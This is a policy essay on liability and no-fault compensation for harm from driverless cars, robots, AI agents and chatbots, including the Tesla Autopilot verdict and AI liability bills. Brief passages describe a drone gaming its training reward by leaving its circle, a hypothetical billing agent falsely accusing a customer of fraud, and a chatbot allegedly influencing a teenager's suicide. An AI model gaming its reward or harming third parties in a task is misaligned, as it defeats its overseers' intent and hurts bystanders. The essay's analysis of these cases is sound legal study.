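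Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan would remove this disadvantage. In the Cato Institute article, he proposes making automakers responsible for all new cars, covering property damage as well as injuries. Health insurers and taxpayers now bear much of the cost of crashes, so the price of a car doesn't reflect how dangerous it is. Under Logue's plan, the price would reflect that danger, and a safer car would have a price advantage from the first day. Because the plan covers all new cars, Congress wouldn't need to set a threshold or define "driverless."

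One objection is that carmakers cannot control bad drivers. Logue answers that carmakers could pass the risk by contract to auto insurers, which already track speeding and hard braking and can charge reckless drivers more. Carmakers could also lease cars and take them back from people who become uninsurable. He does not resolve the problem that new cars would cost more than used ones sold without the charge, which would be hard on poor families and might keep older cars on the road. He also does not settle how long a manufacturer would remain responsible for a car.

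Logue's proposal is also an objection to the decision to wait for more experience with driverless cars. Ordinary cars already injure millions of people a year, so a fund for all cars would have plenty of data immediately. But it would have far more opponents, as the stalled no-fault movement suggests.

In Jotwell, Bublick raises a related doubt, that the "new legal regime" is mostly the old idea of enterprise liability. She thinks scholars must defend enterprise liability in general, because a driverless car, like many products, is only one of several causes of a crash. She also suggests fining companies for each driving error, such as running a red light, instead of for each injury. Recent events make this more attractive, because a charge based on injuries would not cover dangerous driving that hurts no one. In the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district recorded at least 25 cases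 of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the violations continued after Waymo changed its software.

Other critics think liability of any kind holds the technology back. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the injury industry the biggest obstacle to adopting safer cars. Yet Waymo reached 15 metropolitan areas while accepting liability for its driving. Changing Lanes also cites an example from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. In 1993, experts expected features such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless legislatures limited liability, but carmakers sold them widely over the next 25 years without such limits.

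### Does the rule have to be national?

Calo also objected that a federal statute would stop states and courts from experimenting while the technology was still changing. Even workers' compensation, the model for MER, is state law and varies from place to place. Abraham and Rabin partly agreed, which was one reason for their threshold. But they added that waiting amounts to choosing product liability law, which will govern driverless cars unless Congress replaces it.

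By December 2024 Rabin sounded more certain. "You can't have tort in one state and a no-fault system in another," he told the Daily Journal, citing how much Americans move around. But some states already have no-fault insurance for ordinary cars and others do not. Robotaxis cross state lines less than private cars because each fleet serves a limited area. Rabin's argument applies better to a company that sells the same car in 50 states, which is not how the market has developed so far.

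States are acting in the meantime, and Virginia has moved closer to adopting its own rules (Cline, 2026, *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns*). Changing Lanes proposes that states issue permits only to companies that accept full liability for crashes while their systems are driving, and argues that Texas could do this under its 2026 permit law without new legislation. The victim would deal with a single company, as under MER, but without federal limits on compensation. The proposal leaves open whether she would still have to prove that the car drove badly. As of early 2026, no state had tried it.

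Congress has considered national safety rules, but its main bill on self-driving cars would leave compensation to tort law. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from blocking driverless cars whose makers have the required federal safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. According to PolicyRisk, victims could still sue a company that followed the federal rules. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the full committee had passed a different vehicle bill without major provisions on automated driving. A separate transportation bill, BUILD America 250, included rules for automated commercial vehicles.

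Representative Brian Mast of Florida proposed a more drastic change in May 2026. Under current law, a company that meets a federal safety standard can still be liable in tort. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would exempt it from liability for failing to exceed the standard. Mast, like Abraham and Rabin, wanted uniform national rules. But the amendment would take away some victims' claims without compensating them from a fund instead. It would also make the federal standards much more important, though as of late 2024 they had no requirements specific to self-driving.

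### What the Tesla verdict says about juries

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami reached a verdict on a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

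The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million ($19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo), according to Stempel (2026). It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

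Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is from July 9, lists the appeal as pending.

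MER would not have covered this crash, because Autopilot is only a Level 2 system. The design claims also differ from those in most cases about driverless cars. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that McGee was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The first two measures manage a human driver, and a juror can understand them without studying an algorithm.

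The claim about braking is closer to what a cyclist hit by a driverless car would have to prove. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such a system would also brake for phantom hazards and cause other collisions. The jury heard a dispute over this kind of trade-off and still reached a verdict for the plaintiffs, but the verdict does not show how well the jury understood the engineering. The case fits Abraham and Rabin's view that courts can cope with partial automation, but it does not test their prediction about full automation.

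In 2023 two California juries rejected claims against Tesla over Autopilot crashes, one brought by a driver and the other over a driver's death. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. In most states a driver who was 67 percent responsible for the crash would have collected nothing. People hurt by driverless cars will usually resemble the bystanders, and the manufacturer will have no driver to blame. They may therefore win more often than Abraham and Rabin feared, though the $242 million verdict came more than six years after the crash.

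Rabin made such a case sound fairly easy in December 2023. He said that a woman who had done nothing wrong "wouldn't have to show much more" than that the car had behaved unreasonably and its algorithm had a design defect, according to Reuters' *Driverless car problems are outpacing liability laws* (2023). But he thinks juries are poorly equipped to assess whether an algorithm has a design defect.

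Defenders of ordinary tort law value the trial for what it revealed. The judge penalized Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Electrek argues that the verdict matters because jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and compared its marketing with what the system could do. Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped create modern auto safety law, makes a broader case for the courts in *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026). He warns that a California ballot initiative and a vote in Congress threaten 60 years of legal protection, and challenges companies to prove in court that their technology is safe.

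Under MER, if the car had been driverless, the victims could still have sought punitive damages, which made up $200 million of the $243 million verdict. But Benavides's heirs would have received at most $1 million from the fund, compared with the $19.5 million that the jury required Tesla to pay her estate. The business groups call verdicts of this size an "innovation tax." That objection is weaker for Autopilot than for driverless cars, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*.

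### Rabin's forecast of a retreat

In August 2023, just after California allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid robotaxis around the clock in San Francisco, Rabin told Stanford Law School that a fairly small number of serious injuries or major traffic disruptions would cause regulators, or the companies themselves, to retreat rather hastily.

Within two months he seemed to be right. In October a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit and dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The injury was only one cause. Changing Lanes blames Cruise's lack of candor with California regulators after the crash, when General Motors had already lost more than $10 billion on the company.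 The settlement with the pedestrian was far smaller, between $8 million and $12 million.

Waymo kept expanding, despite incidents of the kind Rabin had in mind. One of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. In 2026 as many as five of its cars blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin, according to DeGeurin's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026). Federal regulators responded with new rules instead of a ban, and in July they were working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). They have also proposed loosening the rules to let highly automated cars do without brake pedals, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

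Rabin's forecast was right about Cruise but not about the industry as a whole. His view of the remedy changed little. In December 2024 he told the Daily Journal that a no-fault system would be best for both compensation and deterrence once driverless cars became dominant.

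## Could the same approach cover harm from other AI systems?

Abraham and Rabin based their case on courts' difficulty in assessing the software in automated vehicles. In *Commuting to Mars*, Ryan Calo pointed out that judges and juries would find the software in drones, delivery carts and surgical robots just as hard to assess, and wondered what could justify an elaborate scheme for vehicles alone. The problem also predates driverless cars. When Congress wanted to know whether a software fault was making ordinary Toyotas accelerate suddenly, the Department of Transportation had to ask for help from NASA, which cleared the software.

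Abraham and Rabin agreed in *The Future is Almost Here* that their theory may extend "well beyond" driverless cars. They wrote that a single system for all accidental physical harm might be attractive, but might also be unwise or even dangerous. New Zealand has such a system, with mixed results. They considered one impossible in the United States, which usually reforms one problem at a time. For example, workers' compensation covered only injuries at work, although its logic applied elsewhere, and Congress later created separate funds for vaccine injuries and the victims of September 11. They thought reforms for drones and surgical robots could wait until they were needed.

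That describes American reform accurately, but it doesn't help decide which problem reform should address next. Rabin does not appear to have taken a public position on chatbots or other general-purpose AI. His remarks to Stanford Law School in 2023 and to the Daily Journal in 2024 were about vehicles.

Abraham has since written about AI harm in general with a different co-author. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) favors several rules over one. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the draft in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, some harms would fall under products liability or strict liability, others under negligence, and for some nobody would be liable. Opaque software was a main reason for the 2019 proposal to take driverless cars out of tort law, but Abraham and Sharkey call the difficulties of the "black box" only "seemingly insurmountable."

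### Delivery robots and surgical robots

Five features make MER practical for cars. The scheme covers only bodily injury, each car has an identifiable maker, and the people inside have almost no control over the driving. It is usually obvious whether the car's operation caused the injury. Crashes are also common enough for the fund to predict its costs and compare manufacturers.

A sidewalk delivery robot that knocks someone over has the first four features, and so does a drone. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, describe a self-flying drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and head for its center. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to start again, so it learned that the best way to reach the center from near the edge was to leave the circle. If it had hit a passerby on the way out, she would have had trouble identifying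 the defect, since the software had learned what its training rewarded. Under a scheme like MER, she would only have to show that the drone hit her.

Lemley and Casey suggest that the law of robots should rely more on no-fault compensation, but add that the law also has to change how robots behave. MER's charge on manufacturers is meant to do that, but it works best when injuries are frequent. Delivery robots are small and slow, and may hurt too few people to show which maker's robots are safer. Congress could put them in the same fund as cars, but it would need a different rule for when coverage starts, because there are no human-driven sidewalk robots against which to measure a 25 percent share.

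The approach would be harder to apply to surgical robots, even though the injuries are bodily. A robot guided by a surgeon resembles a partly automated car, which Abraham and Rabin left out of their proposal because the fund would have to separate the human's mistakes from the system's. A robot that operated alone would avoid this problem, but it would be harder to tell whether the robot caused the injury. The cause is clear when a car breaks a healthy cyclist's leg, whereas a surgical patient is already ill and may bleed or develop an infection even after a flawless operation.

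A fund that paid for every bad outcome of robotic surgery would charge manufacturers for harm caused by patients' own diseases. If it paid only for outcomes that better surgery would have avoided, its staff would have to compare the robot's performance with an alternative, as courts do now. The hospital may also be a better choice of payer than the manufacturer, because it selects the patients and maintains the equipment. In 1993, Abraham, Rabin and Paul Weiler wanted to try no-fault compensation in hospitals.

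### AI agents

General-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, lack most of the five features. Suppose a shop uses an agent to chase unpaid bills. One company trained the model, another built the billing product with it, and the shop's owner gave the agent access to email and told it to be firm. The agent wrongly tells a customer's bank that she has committed fraud, and the bank withdraws her loan.

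MER would pay her nothing, because she has no bodily injury. A fund could cover financial losses too, but no schedule of benefits sets an amount for a lost loan or a damaged reputation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, and it would also have raised the question of which country's law applied. A federal fund could also have trouble collecting from a developer with no American business.

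Covering such losses would also upset the trade at the center of MER, in which victims give up the right to sue in return for easier payment. The customer might have a claim for defamation, but many people harmed by agents would have no claim to give up. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, points out that negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, or a chatbot engages a child in sexualized conversation and causes severe distress, the victim may get no compensation under existing negligence law. Companies have little reason to accept a fund in exchange for immunity if they don't face much liability in the first place.

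It is also unclear which company should pay. The model's developer could have trained it to be more careful about accusations, the billing company could have blocked messages to banks, and the owner could have read the emails before they went out. MER treats an owner's negligence as a rare exception. But a user's instructions affect almost everything an agent does, so the exception would come up in a large share of claims.

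David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, thinks this is a reason to spare developers from liability. In The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, he argues that a developer cannot know exactly how people use its product, and that nobody holds Microsoft liable when a money launderer uses Excel. The comparison is reasonable for a user who sets out to commit a crime, but it fits the billing agent poorly, because the shop's owner never asked it to accuse anyone and, unlike a spreadsheet, it can decide to write to a bank.

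The losses would also be harder to predict. Most car crashes happen separately, whereas a flaw in a popular model could cause the same mistake in thousands of businesses on one day. According to Puro's *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?* (2026), the tort scholar Gregory Keating has noticed insurers retreating from AI coverage because they fear such correlated losses. But Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies for chatbot errors. Both can be true if insurers will cover small, separate mistakes but not a failure that affects all their customers at once. Driverless cars carry some of this risk, since a bad update can reach a whole fleet, but their errors are confined to the road.

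### Character.AI and harm through conversation

Some claims against AI companies do involve deaths. Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters and companions. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense emotional bond with one of the chatbots, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A federal judge let the suit proceed in 2025. Ramakrishnan notes that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

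MER's causal test would not have settled that question easily. Abraham and Rabin exclude a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car, because the injury results from her own act. A suicide is also the person's own act, but the complaint is that the chatbot influenced it. The fund's staff would have to judge how much the conversations mattered compared with everything else in the person's life, which is the kind of inquiry MER was designed to avoid.

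A looser test would be expensive. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A fund that paid $1 million for each death would owe $1 billion a year, and nearly all of its payments could be for deaths the company did not cause. Driverless cars do not create this problem, because hardly anyone hit by a car would have suffered the same injury that day anyway.

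The vaccine-injury fund handles a similar uncertainty with a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after a listed vaccine, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A chatbot fund could use a similar presumption when the records show specified conduct by the chatbot, such as encouraging a user to harm himself. That would help families who cannot prove what the user was thinking. But the fund would then have to judge what the chatbot said, so it would no longer cover all harm from the product's operation.

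Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for the courts. A plaintiff could reach a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence that its developer was careless. She would still have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury.

Defendants sued over harm caused by words can also raise free-speech defenses that don't apply to a car crash. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, according to the Free Speech Center, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a book because it feared that liability would inhibit people from sharing ideas. The same issue now arises over AI output. One tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. A fund might avoid part of the dispute, since no court would have to find the words wrongful. Companies could still object to a charge that rose with the harm their chatbots' words caused.

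The stronger argument for a fund is that AI companies can fail. Suppose a chatbot company went bankrupt, its platform sold for $32 million, and 100 families each had a valid injury claim for $1 million. If the sale were the only source of money, the families would receive at most 32 cents on the dollar. Any secured lenders would usually be paid first, which would leave the families with less.

Under a scheme like MER, the fund would owe the families the full benefit and the rest of the industry would cover the shortfall. Garcia also had a claim against Google, but victims of other startups may have no second defendant. The fund would have to collect early, because under experience rating a company that goes bankrupt soon after its product hurts people never pays the higher charge. Advance deposits or compulsory insurance would reduce that problem but would also make it harder to start a company.

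### Proposals for strict liability and insurance

Few victims of harm from AI now seem to receive compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined how companies and others responded to reported AI incidents and found compensation in 65 of them, or 6.13 percent. Some of the other incidents probably caused no loss that anyone should pay for, and confidential settlements would not show up in the count.

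The proposal closest to MER in structure borrows from the liability rules for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for defined "Critical AI Occurrences," such as attacks on important infrastructure that cost more than a set amount. The liability would be capped, and it would be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim from nobody else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) develops the insurance side. The cap is meant to help make the risk insurable. The 2024 paper answers the concern that a cap would weaken a developer's reason to be careful by arguing that a company's liability is usually limited anyway by what it can pay.

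Like the nuclear model, MER imposes strict, capped liability on one company. But MER deals with frequent accidents, while the nuclear model deals with disasters that may never have happened before. Without a history of claims, an insurer could not use experience rating and would have to set each developer's premium by inspecting its safety measures. The government might also have to pay for losses beyond the cap, as Tran says it sometimes does for nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly serve the public.

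Other scholars would start with a single service, which is closer to Abraham and Rabin's advice. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes that companies selling AI legal advice carry insurance that pays users directly for the system's errors. The provider is easy to identify, and users don't need a lawyer to file a claim. But the insurer must decide whether the advice was wrong and what the user would have gained from better advice. For example, a person who lost her home after a bad answer about eviction law might have lost it even with correct advice.

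*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts insurance as a way to decide who pays but warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. To counter this, it proposes tying liability to whether the company verified the limits on its agent's actions. MER uses experience rating to counter moral hazard. Applying experience rating to AI agents would require regulators to assign each loss to the developer, the deployer or the user.

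Ramakrishnan lists Abraham and Rabin among the scholars who would displace negligence, but defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models. A developer doesn't collect most of the benefit its models bring to others, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold useful functions. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, and a developer liable for every attack might refuse to release it. A court applying negligence can take the benefit to defenders into account. Abraham and Rabin's answer for cars was that profits would be large enough to keep manufacturers in the market. That is less reassuring when so much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

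He also admits that liability has a serious drawback because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. A no-fault fund would partly avoid this problem, since the company would owe the same ordinary benefits whether or not it had known of the danger. But victims could still use the company's research to prove causation, or to seek punitive damages if the scheme allowed them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation before release.

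### Bills in Congress and the European directive

American legislators have mostly tried to make more lawsuits possible rather than replace them. California bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Its law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires companies to disclose safety protocols and report serious incidents but creates no new liability for harm, according to the California State Senate. In Congress, the AI-LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue AI developers under principles drawn from products liability.

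The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their training data and testing. Doctors and lawyers who used the AI would remain liable to their patients and clients, VentureBeat reports. MER also offers companies immunity, but it requires them to pay victims in return, which the RISE Act would not.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill that takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly liable, and the companies and people using the models would be exempt. Victims could sue, including in class actions, and would keep their negligence claims. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from it for five years, even if someone else had modified it.

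The bill would also void contracts that make customers reimburse the developer. Abraham and Rabin, by contrast, rely on contracts to divide costs between carmakers and their suppliers. The institute evidently expects large AI developers to use contracts to push the costs onto smaller companies. That fear is reasonable where a few developers supply everyone else.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would probably help the shop's customer, who never used the agent. It might not help a chatbot's own user, whereas MER covers a car's passengers as well as people outside it. A developer could also argue that the user had asked for the action. Unlike MER, the bill would leave stronger state laws in place. As of December 4, 2026, it was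 a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A Senate draft from September 2026 was closer to a negligence rule. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The European Union still requires a defect but has made it easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. A judge can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Tran notes that a companion directive on AI liability never passed.

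The cyclist whom a driverless car failed to detect against the sun would have a better chance under the directive than under the American design test, and the directive would not cap her damages, as MER would. She might still have to go to court, and she could lose if the manufacturer proved its software sound. The shop's customer would have no claim for her lost loan, because the directive does not cover purely financial harm. It does cover medically recognized psychological injury, and it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.
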